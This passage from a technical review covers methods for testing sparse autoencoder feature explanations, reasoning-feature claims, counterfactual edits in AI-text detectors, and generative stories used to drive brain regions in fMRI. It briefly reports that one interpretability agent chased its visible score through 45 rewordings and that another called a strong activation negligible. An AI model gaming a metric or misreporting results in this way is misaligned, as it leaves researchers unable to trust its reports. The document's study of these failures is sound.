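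The gap between the two scores suggests that many one-pass explanations are too broad, as "sweet fruit" was for the watermelon feature. For example, a model given the explanation "n't contractions" will predict high activations on the right tokens in corpus passages that contain "can't", but a writer given the same explanation may rarely write "can't".

Generative accuracy can also be high for explanations that are too narrow, so a rise in that score alone would be hard to interpret. Predictive accuracy helps detect this problem because its passages include medium and low activations. Predictive accuracy didn't fall at any of the 12 layers, which suggests that SAGE usually narrowed the explanations without losing much of what the corpus examples covered.

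Some of the gap in generative accuracy may exist because SAGE keeps hypotheses that lead to activating text, which is nearly what that metric tests. Predictive accuracy measures a different task, so it is better evidence of a general improvement, but it improved only slightly.

### Weaknesses in the design

With ten features per layer, a single feature that goes from 0 to 1 raises the average by 0.1, so the gain at layer 11 of Qwen3-4B could come mostly from one feature. The gain of 0.55 in GPT-OSS-20B would require improvement on at least six of the ten. SAGE also had higher generative accuracy at all 12 layers, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 times if the two methods were equally good. The evidence that SAGE does better is therefore convincing, but the size of its gain at any one layer is uncertain.

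The one-pass scores are low but plausible. In *SAEExplainer*, one-pass explanations from GPT-5 had a generative accuracy of 19% to 54% across six layers of other models.

Setting the pass mark at half the highest corpus activation favors explanations of a feature's strongest triggers. If one unusual passage reaches 40 and the other nine reach about 18, the pass mark is 20, so a sentence that activates the feature only as strongly as those nine will fail. An explanation that also covers weaker activations may be more accurate but score lower.

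Using GPT-5 in every role creates a different problem. GPT-5 can't change the measured activations, but it chooses the hypotheses, the texts and the verdicts, so a possibility it overlooks may never be tested. An adversarial search, such as those researchers have run against claimed reasoning features, is at least designed to prove an explanation wrong.

All of SAGE's hypotheses also start from corpus examples, so it can miss triggers absent from those examples, such as the past celebrities in ContextBench.

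Han and colleagues ran one ablation, an experiment that changes part of a system to see how much it matters, but they didn't change the loop of testing and revising. They varied a number k and measured predictive accuracy, which was 0.648 at k = 5, 0.664 at 10 and 0.667 at 15. Going from 10 to 15 also used 19% more tokens per round. They describe k as the number of initial explanations in this experiment, but elsewhere as the number of corpus examples. The second seems more likely, since their main setup had ten examples and four hypotheses. They didn't compare SAGE with a version that writes four hypotheses and never tests them, so their results can't show how much the testing contributes.

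### Does the loop help?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, provide some of the missing evidence. They built an agent called DAFI and compared it with SAGE on 100 features from Gemma 2 2B. A model wrote texts that fit each explanation and near misses that fell just outside it. Coverage is the share of matching texts that activated the feature, and boundary rejection is the share of near misses that didn't:

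| Explanation | Coverage | Boundary rejection |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 84.6% | 72.8% |
| DAFI, before revision | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| DAFI, after revision | 91.6% | 91.2% |

SAGE's explanations did well on matching texts, but the feature also fired on more than a quarter of the near misses. The explanations were therefore often too narrow, the error that SAGE's own generative test is least able to detect.

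Before any revision, DAFI's explanations did about as well as those from SAGE on what appear to be the same features. This suggests that a good first prompt can achieve much of what SAGE's loop does. However, DAFI's prompt calls for explicit exclusions, which suits a test that includes near misses.

Revision then raised both of DAFI's scores by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points. The true benefit is probably smaller, because DAFI revises an explanation until it passes these tests or runs out of attempts, and it can replace the test texts along the way. Liu and colleagues also report the scores from the best round. A new set of texts, written by a different model after the explanation is final, would give a fairer estimate.

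DAFI can also start without corpus examples. It puts each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 ordinary tokens after a start-of-text marker and records which activate the feature. For one feature, Neuronpedia's 45 examples were mostly about the word "the". The scan found 22 activating tokens, including "InThe" and the Italian "nei" and "nella", and none of the 22 appeared in those examples. The feature seems to respond to words for "in the" in several languages.

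Single tokens can't reveal a feature that depends on context. Another feature fired on none of the tokens alone, but when DAFI put "Despite" before them, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". Starting from corpus examples still worked better on average. After revision, the harmonic mean of coverage and boundary rejection was 91.4% with corpus examples and 88.5% with the token scan. The scan takes about 0.6 million tokens for one feature, compared with 4.7 million for the corpus search. But for all 100 features, it used 86% more tokens than the corpus search because some features needed many extra scans.

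*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tested the revision of explanations, using 12 matching texts and 12 controls per hypothesis. The agent revised each explanation up to four times, then ranked the revisions and the original on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

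These figures are less impressive than they seem because the revisions outnumber the original. If there are four revisions and one original, all equally good, a revision will come first 80% of the time. Gemini's result matches that figure. With Claude, a revision came first for 50 of 60 features, when chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the original won more often than chance would predict. Individual revisions can still be useful. One changed an explanation from technology and troubleshooting to informal French phrases, which the original had missed. Comparing the original with only the final revision would test the loop better.

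Results on corpus scores are also mixed. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 that writes activating texts, near misses and matched pairs that differ in one element. They compared it on 27 features with Delphi, EleutherAI's software that generates explanations in one pass. The average of the detection, fuzzing and embedding scores was 81.6% for the agent and 83.8% for Delphi. Human experts who could test their own prompts scored 67.6%.

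The human experts' result suggests that these scores can penalize careful explanations. For one feature, the experts' explanation covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59% on detection. Delphi's explanation was just "so far", and scored 97.5%. The agent also learned to pursue the score, and in one run it stopped investigating and tried 45 rewordings to gain about 2%. An agent that can see its score therefore also needs to be evaluated on a separate, hidden test.

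Revision may help more on difficult features. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp* (2026), agents that tested new text and revised their explanations improved prediction accuracy by 7.7% over existing methods on hard-to-interpret features. SAGE's random samples would include many easier features, for which one pass may be enough.

### Finding a feature for a concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reversed the task by giving an agent a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and asking it to find the best matching feature among 131,072 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. The agent wrote its own texts, saw which features fired on them, and could test particular features before choosing one. Ten agents each attempted 20 tasks three times.

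The researchers scored each chosen feature on texts the agent hadn't seen. One score measures how highly the feature ranks among all those active on matching text, relative to a reference feature that experts had chosen. Another measures how well it separates matching texts from near misses and unrelated ones, using 2W − 1, the same formula as clarity. The third measures how strongly steering with the feature brings the concept into the model's output:

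| | Rank | Separation | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3, the best agent overall | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |

Agents came close to the experts on separation, the score most relevant to testing an explanation. The true gap may be even smaller, because the researchers used the evaluation texts to choose the expert features.

The agents often wrote good near misses. For example, Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature about cats and found one with an activation of 32.9 on sentences about cats. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer", which reached 44.0, and "Catalytic converter", which reached 24.5. The feature was responding to the letters "cat", so the agent rejected it.

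They were less reliable at interpreting the results. In one search for a Portuguese feature, the same model wrote a Portuguese sentence and its English translation, then chose a feature that fired more strongly on the English (4.5) than on the Portuguese (3.8). GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms even though the feature's activation reached 70.3 on a medical history with no symptoms. The agent described that activation as negligible.

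Writing more texts didn't guarantee a better choice. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 115 texts per search and scored 57.3 overall, while Kimi K3 averaged 39 and scored 65.8. SAGE leaves the same kind of judgment to its analyzer, so researchers who use such an agent should check the recorded activations as well as the agent's verdicts. A fixed rule could catch the clearest mistakes, for example by rejecting any explanation whose near misses activate the feature as strongly as its matching texts.

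## Counterexamples and paraphrases: testing claimed reasoning features

SAGE tests hypotheses about a feature to arrive at a good explanation. Researchers can also use generated text to challenge an explanation that others have proposed. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used it to challenge the claim that some dictionary features detect reasoning.

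### Why a contrast can't settle the claim

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Several groups have reported features linked to this reasoning. In an announcement titled *under the hood of a reasoning model*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes features in the model R1 for behaviors such as backtracking, or abandoning one approach to try another. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* that amplifying the features they had identified improved performance on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and lengthened the chains of thought by 20.5%.

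Researchers often look for reasoning features by running chains of thought and ordinary text through the model and picking the features that are more active on the chains of thought. But chains of thought also use words like "wait", "let" and "so" more often than ordinary text does. A feature that fires on the word "wait" will pass this test even if it has nothing to do with backtracking.

Contrasts between good and bad reasoning have a similar problem. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning that earned a high reward in training with reasoning that earned a low one. A small set of features separated the two groups well. But 99% of the high-reward solutions had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. They concluded that the features mostly separated complete solutions from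 incomplete ones.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to learn such cues. They suppose that the hidden state on reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction for a cue such as "wait", and a is its strength. The rest of the reasoning, g, has overall size b and varies randomly and evenly across k − 1 other directions, so each of those directions has a typical strength of only b/√(k − 1). A common form of SAE training penalizes activations with weight λ. In this model, the penalty reduces each activation by λ/2, or to zero if it was smaller than λ/2.

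Suppose a and b are both 1, k is 101 and λ is 0.6. The cue's activation is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The other 100 directions have a typical strength of 0.1, so each exceeds 0.3 only about 0.3% of the time. The SAE keeps 49% of the cue and about 0.04% of everything else, measured by squared size.

This result depends on the assumption that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If backtracking had one, the SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps the cue. The argument explains how a contrast could find only cues, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

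### The candidate features

Ma and colleagues set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It has to activate reliably on reasoning in many domains and much less on other text. It must not activate on non-reasoning text merely because the text contains phrases typical of reasoning. And its activation should stay about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

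Their main experiments used three layers each from Google's Gemma 3 12B and 4B, and one layer from a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. For each layer, they compared ordinary text from the Pile with solutions to hard math problems, and separately with answers to general questions. Each of these 14 comparisons used 1,000 passages of each kind, with up to 64 tokens per passage. They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between the mean activations on the two kinds of text divided by their pooled standard deviation. They kept the top 100 features from each comparison, for a total of 1,400 candidates, counting a feature again if it appeared in more than one comparison.

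Most of these candidates were weak detectors of reasoning text. In one comparison, Ma and colleagues also selected the 100 features that best ranked reasoning passages above ordinary ones. Given a random passage of each kind, these features ranked the pair correctly only 67% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. The lists also differed between the two sources of reasoning text. In the six Gemma layers, the top 100 for math and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features, though a feature that detected reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

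### Inserting words into ordinary text

The first test, token injection, checks whether a few words are enough to activate a feature. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens and short phrases on which it fired most strongly in the reasoning text. They then inserted some of these into 500 ordinary passages and compared the activations with those on 500 unaltered ones. In the simplest version, they put three tokens at the start. If a feature fired most on "wait", "so" and "let", a passage about a museum would begin with those three words and then continue as before. They tried eight ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by the largest effect:

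| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of the 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each contrast showed at least a small effect. The results were weaker in two older models, Gemma 2 9B and 2B, where that share was as low as 43% and at most 8% of candidates showed a large effect.

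Ma and colleagues report that inserted tokens raised activations to about the level of real reasoning text, and the average in the contrast they examined did rise from 417 to 550, compared with 558 on reasoning text. But a few features with very high activations can dominate an average. The median rose only from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 measured on reasoning text.

The test also lacks a useful control. Three stray words at the start of a passage make it odd, and the oddness alone might change some activations. Inserting three unrelated words would show how much of the effect comes from the particular tokens.

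Even with that control, token injection would show only that certain words can raise a feature's activation, not that the feature requires them. A feature that responded both to "wait" and to backtracking phrased without it would also activate when "wait" was inserted. But Ma and colleagues advanced only the features with negligible effects to the next test. They didn't check whether the other 1,036 candidates, including 255 with small effects, also activate on reasoning without the cue words.

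### Writing counterexamples

For the second test, Ma and colleagues sampled up to 20 of the remaining features from each contrast, which gave 248. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then tried to break the link between each feature and reasoning:

1. Gemini sees the feature's strongest tokens and phrases, along with some reasoning passages that activate it and the activation on each token. It guesses what pattern the feature detects.
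2. It writes five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. A text counts as a false positive if its activation is above half the feature's maximum on the reasoning passages.
3. It paraphrases reasoning passages that strongly activate the feature, keeping the meaning but avoiding the pattern. It writes five of these as well. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if its activation is below a tenth of the threshold in step 2, or 5% of the maximum.
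4. The process repeats until there are at least three false positives and three false negatives, or until it has run for ten rounds.
5. Gemini reviews the evidence and decides whether the feature is a genuine reasoning feature.

If a feature's maximum activation is 100, a false positive must activate it above 50, and a false negative must keep it below 5. In the first version of the paper, the false negatives were new reasoning texts. Paraphrases are a fairer test because the feature fired on the originals, so if it doesn't fire on a paraphrase, the cause must be something the paraphrase changed.

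None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini classified 236 of them as false leads with high confidence. The result was the same for another 117 features from Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on the "I" in "First, I need to". Its activation was about 677 both on passages that planned a solution and on "First, I need to wipe the table." It did not fire on a paraphrased math problem that included the sentence "She lost 1 stamp so subtraction is the right step." The feature had passed the token-injection test, perhaps because its trigger is longer than the three-token phrases used there. Generated text can reveal such triggers because it can include a whole phrase in a natural sentence.

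### Could any feature pass?

A long enough search will find some errors in almost any detector. Suppose a feature gives the wrong result on 10% of Gemini's attempts to produce a false positive and 10% of its attempts to produce a false negative. Ten rounds allow 50 attempts of each kind, so the chance of finding at least three errors of each kind is about 79%. Even ordinary features in a good dictionary miss some close imitations of their activating text, so the false negatives alone would not be strong evidence against the feature.

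Ma and colleagues don't give the share of attempts that failed, but they report the number of search rounds for 153 features, which gives some idea. The search finished in one round for 31% of these features and in two for another 44%, while only three features reached the limit of ten. For a feature with a 10% error rate, the search would have less than a 1% chance of finishing within two rounds. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have to be around 40% for three quarters of the searches to finish within two rounds. Most of these features therefore did badly on texts written to fool them, and a long search for rare mistakes doesn't explain the result.

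Some of the texts may not have been valid tests. In one supposed false positive, the narrator checks whether a car's tires are properly inflated, looks for the recommended pressure and works out which tire looks low. This passage seems to contain "deliberative planning", which Ma and colleagues count as reasoning. Some paraphrases leave out reasoning that was in the original. For one feature, the original passage planned how to add support for several languages to a piece of software, but the paraphrase only stated that translation isn't enough and that the code has to change. Much of the planning is gone, so even a feature that detects reasoning might not fire on it. The paraphrased math problems are more convincing because they still work through the steps.

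Gemini both wrote the texts and made the final classification. The paper reports no check by human raters who didn't know the activations, which would have helped with these borderline cases.

It also reports no positive control, a feature that should pass the test. Ma and colleagues could have run the same procedure on a feature for a concrete topic, such as a particular bridge, or on an artificial feature with a known trigger. If those features also failed, the result for reasoning features would mean much less.

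In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a positive control. They trained SAEs on the average hidden state over passages of 32 to 512 tokens rather than on single tokens. Their example of backtracking without the word "wait" is a sentence about finding a route blocked and trying another, which they contrast with "Please wait by the entrance". When they removed such cue words from passages with backtracking, one of their SAEs still detected 66% of the passages, while two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. Sensitivity alone doesn't rule out false alarms, and the test used a fixed set of texts, which is easier than a search that adapts to each feature. Still, the result shows that an SAE can detect some reasoning without the usual words, and it supports Ma and colleagues' doubts about the token-level SAEs that most researchers use.

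### How far the result reaches

Ma and colleagues say their definition of a reasoning feature is intentionally strict. It requires a single feature to respond to reasoning in general, across subjects and styles. Goodfire's claim about backtracking is narrower. A perfect backtracking detector would not activate on most logical deductions, so it would fail the general definition even if Goodfire's claim were correct. Testing Goodfire's claim would require passages with and without backtracking.

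Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual features chosen by contrasts. They don't rule out features that respond partly to cue words and partly to reasoning, or information about reasoning that is spread across many features. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) provides some evidence for the second possibility. A small network used all of a reasoning step's sparse features to predict whether the step was correct, and it was at least 10% more accurate than always guessing the more common answer. But the network may have relied partly on surface cues, as the features that Nagilla and colleagues studied did.

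The researchers who had reported reasoning features don't appear to have published a reply. Galichin and colleagues would have some grounds for one, because the features they highlighted may not be among the ones that failed. They started from a list of reasoning words, while Ma and colleagues used the same SAE for the DeepSeek model but selected features differently.

Their steering results are harder to use as a defense. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work in which making a model write "wait" instead of ending its reasoning improved its math scores. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) looked for features that promote keywords for particular reasoning strategies, and steering with them improved accuracy by 7 percentage points. A feature can therefore improve a model's reasoning by making certain words more likely, even if it doesn't detect reasoning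 in the input.

Ma and colleagues' own steering experiment also leaves open whether the features represent reasoning. They amplified three features, one at a time, to twice their maximum activation. On 30 competition math problems, the model's score fell from 8 correct to 6 with one feature and to 3 with another, and stayed at 8 with the third. Such strong steering might harm a model's writing whatever the feature represents.

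### Changing one property at a time

Ma and colleagues' texts often differ from the original passages in topic, grammar and length as well as in the suspected cue. With counterfactual texts that change only one property, also called minimal edits, any change in activation is easier to explain. To separate a cue from reasoning, a researcher needs four versions of a passage. Here are invented activations for two features:

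| Version of the passage | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking, with "wait" | 8 | 8 |
| No backtracking, with "wait" | 7 | 3 |
| Backtracking, without "wait" | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Feature A detects the word "wait". Feature B responds to both backtracking and "wait", since adding backtracking raises its activation by 5 and adding "wait" raises it by 3. A would fail Ma and colleagues' thresholds. B would pass, because 3 is less than half of 8 and 5 is well above the limit for a false negative. Comparing the four versions shows that B responds partly to "wait", which a pass or fail verdict would hide.

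A control edit helps rule out that any change would have had the same effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a set of 32,000 prompts built this way to study how models make verbs agree with their subjects. In the invented example "The key near the cabinets", changing "key" to "keys" changes the expected next verb from "is" to "are". Changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" also changes a noun's number, but the verb should still be "is". A feature whose activation changes only after the first edit probably tracks the subject, while one whose activation changes after both may respond to any plural. The researchers kept the prompts the same length in tokens, with matching words in the same positions. They used the prompts to find features that influence the choice of verb, but the same design works for testing what activates a feature.

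### Editing one feature out of a document

Templates work well for grammar but not for most real documents. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to make the edits instead. Its detectors of AI-written text add up the weighted activations of SAE features. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a document and the description of one feature active in it, and asked it to rewrite the document to remove only that feature.

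The researchers used 500 human-written and 500 AI-written documents from each of two collections, one of academic peer reviews and one of general text. For each document, they sampled up to 50 features to remove. This produced between 16,000 and 40,000 rewrites, depending on the detector and collection.

To check the edits, they measured how much the activation of the targeted feature changed, and how much the other active features changed on average. A shift of 1 equals a feature's typical activation. They also compared each edit's effect on the detector's score with the effect of setting the feature to zero inside the detector. If the edit removed that feature and nothing else, the two effects should match. These are the ranges across three detectors, using only features whose descriptions predicted their activations well:

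| | Peer reviews | General text |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the targeted feature | 0.55–0.74 | 0.37–0.63 |
| Average shift in each other feature | 0.07–0.14 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Features for which both effects had the same direction | 89–99% | 60–81% |
| Correlation between the two effects | 0.80–0.81 | 0.41–0.62 |

The edits were fairly well targeted, especially in peer reviews, but far from minimal. With the detector fine-tuned on peer reviews, the targeted feature shifted by 0.74 and each of the others by 0.14 on average. About 50 features contribute to that detector's score on a typical document, so the others together shifted by nearly 7, or about nine times as much as the target. These shifts are absolute values, so they don't show whether an edit raised or lowered the activation.

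Individual features show how much the quality of the edits varied. A positive effect here means that the feature had pushed the score toward "AI-written":

| Feature | Shift in target | Average shift in others | Effect of zeroing | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "paper" in reviews | 1.04 | 0.04 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| The word "is" after a subject | 0.94 | 0.18 | −0.30 | −0.91 |
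| Periods and apostrophes in general text | 0.01 | 0.22 | +0.37 | −0.12 |

Replacing "paper" is easy, and the two effects almost match. Removing "is" requires restructuring sentences, which changes other features and triples the effect on the score. Ordinary prose needs periods, so the last edit barely changed its target and changed other things instead. A researcher who looked only at the detector's score would have drawn the wrong conclusion about that feature. Measuring the other features after each edit lets researchers discard such cases.

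Better descriptions led to better edits. For one detector of AI-written peer reviews, the correlation between the two effects was 0.78 for the quarter of features with the lowest description scores and 0.87 for the quarter with the highest. These features had all passed the minimum score, so the difference might be larger across a whole dictionary.

Deleting the text that a description names can't reveal every mistake in the description, however. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that is described as "Tom" but fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". Deleting "Tom" stops the feature from firing, which seems to confirm the description. Changing "Hello" to "Goodbye" would expose the error, because the feature would stop firing even though "Tom" is still there. Such errors seem to be common. When the researchers had language models turn a sample of descriptions into search patterns,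 about half matched their features almost perfectly, and the other half were too broad to varying degrees.

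## Stories written to drive brain regions: generative causal testing

Researchers can also test claims about the human brain by writing text based on an explanation and measuring the response. A team from Microsoft Research, Columbia University and two University of California campuses, co-led by RJ Antonello, wrote stories designed to activate particular brain regions and had people read them in a scanner. Their method, generative causal testing (GCT), builds on SASC, which chooses an explanation by scoring candidates on generated text. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* presents GCT as a way to turn predictive models that people can't interpret into short claims that an experiment can refute.

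Brain regions are much harder to target than language-model features. A researcher can run thousands of texts through a language model and get an exact activation for each, but a brain scanner gives one noisy reading every two seconds, and a participant can read only a few stories per session. GCT therefore relies mostly on a model that predicts brain responses and uses the scanner only for the final test.

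### From brain scans to stories

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which peak about six seconds after the brain activity that causes them. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, here 2.6 millimeters on each side. A voxel takes the place of a feature, and its response takes the place of the activation. The method has four steps:

1. Three people each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories in the scanner. For each voxel, the researchers fitted a linear model that predicts the response from the hidden states of LLaMA, an open language model, on the same words.
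2. They ran phrases of one to three words through the predictive model. GPT-4 summarized those with the highest predicted responses into a short explanation, such as "food preparation".
3. GPT-4 wrote stories one paragraph at a time. Each paragraph was about a different voxel's explanation and included some of its key phrases.
4. The same three people returned and read the stories in the scanner.

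With 17 voxels per person, the score for a voxel is

d = mean response during its own paragraph − mean response during the other 16 paragraphs

The score is measured in standard deviations of the voxel's response. Each paragraph also serves as a control for the other 16 voxels, so a voxel that responds equally to every story scores zero.

The researchers wrote explanations for 500 voxels per person but tested only 17. They kept the 40 with the highest stability scores, which measure how well two predictive models, built on different language models, agree about which phrases activate the voxel. From those, they picked 17 by hand to get a variety of explanations. The results therefore describe voxels on which the method had a good chance of working.

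### How well the stories worked

Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to the paragraph written for them than to the others. If the explanations were worthless and the voxels independent, a result that good would occur less than once in 100,000 attempts. The average rise was small, at 0.198 standard deviations. If the responses follow a bell curve, a voxel's reading would be higher during its own paragraph than during another only about 56% of the time. For a dictionary feature, that would be a clarity of about 0.11, though a feature's activation, unlike these readings, has no scanner noise.

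To estimate how large the rise could have been, the researchers took the predicted rise for each voxel, cut off implausibly extreme predictions, and scaled the result by the predictive model's noise-corrected accuracy. They did this for the participant who read six stories instead of two. That person's average rise was 0.26, or 28% to 49% of the estimated maximum, which ranged from 0.53 to 0.95 depending on the cutoff. If the same proportions held for all three participants, the maximum for the overall average would be about 0.4 to 0.7.

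This ceiling is a rough estimate. For two voxels, the corrected accuracy was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, and the voxel for "birthdays" exceeded its ceiling under every cutoff.

The birthday voxel's response rose by 0.26, but the researchers doubt that any part of the brain is specific to birthdays and suggest that the voxel may respond to social gatherings in general. A paragraph about a birthday party can't distinguish these two explanations, so paragraphs about weddings and reunions would be a better test. Microsoft Research's statement that a region "lights up only if the explanation is right" is too strong, because an explanation that is too narrow can also pass, as "watermelon" did for a feature that fires on any sweet fruit.

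Many voxels probably respond to several things. The researchers compared their full predictive models with models that used the answer to only one yes-or-no question about the text. The single-question models were about half as accurate on average, and the full model did better for 79% of voxels. But when the researchers wrote stories from two different explanations of the same voxel, usually only one explanation's stories raised the response. They suspect that summarizing only the top phrases caused this. Explanations based on top-activating corpus examples have the same weakness.

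The researchers also used GCT to look for unknown regions. They divided the prefrontal cortex into a grid of small candidate regions, kept those with stable predictions, and wrote stories for each. In one participant, 47 of 73 candidates responded significantly to the stories written for them, but in another only 21 of 128 did. The explanations included dialogue, clock times and measurements, and the regions they described were in similar places in both participants.

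### When a text works only on the predictive model

A story can strongly activate the predictive model and do nothing to the brain. These are some of the results for the participant who read six stories, in standard deviations:

| Explanation | Predicted rise | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Locations | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| Time | 2.25 | 0.16 |
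| Hair and clothing | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | −0.14 |
| Average of all 17 | 1.49 | 0.26 |

The predictions were still useful for ranking the voxels, since predicted and measured rises had a correlation of 0.67 across the 17 voxels. But the predictions were nearly six times too high on average, and the measured response fell slightly in three voxels.

The researchers looked for the cause much as one would for a feature. A language model found that the paragraphs matched their explanations, and how closely they matched was almost unrelated to how well they worked. The paragraphs also raised the predicted responses of most of the voxels they were written for. The most likely cause is therefore the predictive model, which learned from ordinary podcasts. A paragraph packed with measurements is unlike nearly everything in those podcasts, so the model has to extrapolate. Some of its predictions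 were more than 10 standard deviations from the mean.

An earlier experiment had a similar problem with less natural text. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) targeted the whole language network, a group of areas in the left half of the brain. They trained a predictive model on five people's responses to 1,000 six-word sentences, then searched 1.8 million corpus sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. In three new participants, the first set of sentences raised the response 85.7% above the level for ordinary sentences, and the second lowered it 97.5% below that level.

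Tuckute and colleagues also used gradients to turn random sentences into ones with very high or very low predicted responses. In two participants, the high group raised the response by 57%, but the low group did not reduce it. Many of the modified sentences resembled lists of words, which the predictive model had never seen in training. With so few participants, the difference between 57% and 85.7% is uncertain, but the low group's result clearly shows that text can produce the intended prediction without producing the intended brain response.

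Corpus search avoided this problem even though its sentences were not especially fluent. One sentence chosen to raise the response was "Turin loves me not, nor will." Among the ordinary sentences, less probable ones tended to produce stronger responses, with a correlation of −0.30 between log-probability and response. A language-model prior would therefore steer a search away from some of the text that activates this network most, as it would for a feature that responds to misspellings.

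Work on vision has the same gap between model and target. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), researchers turned verbal hypotheses about neurons in the monkey visual system into generated images. The images pushed the predicted responses to the extremes of the range for natural images, but the researchers tested this only on the predictive model. GCT's "surprise" voxel also passed that kind of test. But in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), people viewed the optimized images in a scanner. Four of the five target regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions.

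### Separating properties that usually occur together

The occipital place area (OPA), the parahippocampal place area (PPA) and the retrosplenial cortex (RSC) all respond to places. When the GCT researchers wrote a paragraph for each region, all three paragraphs activated all three regions. They therefore looked for explanations that distinguish the regions, using phrases predicted to raise one region's response while keeping the other two low. The resulting explanations were "location names" for RSC, "unappetizing foods" for PPA, and "spatial positioning and directions" for OPA.

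The prompts for PPA and OPA also included an instruction to avoid specific location names such as "New York". Natural text about finding one's way often includes such names. A corpus therefore contains relatively few passages on the topic without them, but a language model can write as many as the experiment needs.

In one participant, the new paragraphs separated RSC and PPA from their neighbors, but the paragraph for OPA still activated all three regions. In another participant, GCT separated all three. Microsoft Research reports that GCT "teased the three apart" but doesn't mention the failure with OPA in the first participant.

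"Unappetizing foods" is an odd explanation for PPA, a region that responds to places. It makes more sense as a description of how PPA differs from RSC and OPA than of what PPA mainly responds to. The same distinction would matter for two similar dictionary features. Text that activates only one of them helps tell them apart, but an explanation based only on that text could omit everything they have in common.

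The researchers separated properties in two other ways. They chose pairs of voxels with unrelated explanations and wrote stories that targeted first one voxel, then both, then only the other. The responses generally followed this pattern, which is evidence that neither explanation works only because its topic tends to appear with the other's. They also had a model write about one topic while excluding related ones, for example about relationships but without dialogue or introspection. Similar topics then produced more distinct patterns of activity across the brain, which were fairly consistent between participants.

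The researchers tried to activate each of five regions in the language network while keeping the average of the others low, but found no text that worked in either of two people. They take this as strong support for the view that the five regions do the same job. But the method also failed to separate OPA in one person and succeeded in another, so a failure may come from a poor predictive model or noisy measurements rather than from regions that really are alike.

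### Steering and decoding as alternatives

Writing from an explanation limits the search to text that someone can describe in a few words. The researchers also tried two methods without this limit. For the first, steering, they trained a new predictive model on the hidden states of Llama 3 70B. Because this model is linear, its weights for a brain region form a direction in those hidden states. While Llama wrote a story, they pushed its hidden state along this direction before each token.

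The researchers tried 40 steering strengths and scored the text with their main predictive model, which uses an older LLaMA. For one participant, the predicted response rose with the strength until the text began to lose coherence, and then dropped. At very high strengths, Llama 3 often repeated a single token. For another participant, no strength produced a significant rise. They think the text exploited quirks of Llama 3 that the main model lacks.

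Next, they steered whole stories, with a different target for each paragraph. This worked poorly, and neither weaker steering nor more random sampling helped much. It worked better when GPT-5 rewrote the end of each paragraph to reduce repetition, but these stories still scored considerably lower than separately steered paragraphs. Those paragraphs also scored considerably lower than text written from explanations.

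This comparison favors the explanations because they came from phrases that scored highly on the main predictive model, or on its average with a second one. Steering used a different model, so its results had to transfer. The scores are also only predicted responses, so they don't show which kind of text would have worked better in the scanner.

The second alternative, decoding, used an existing decoder that works out what someone heard by analyzing their brain activity. The decoder runs a beam search, keeping the continuations that best account for the recorded response. The researchers gave it an invented response instead, a checkerboard pattern in the prefrontal cortex, and had it find text that would produce this pattern. ChatGPT then made the text more coherent, and a participant read it in the scanner.

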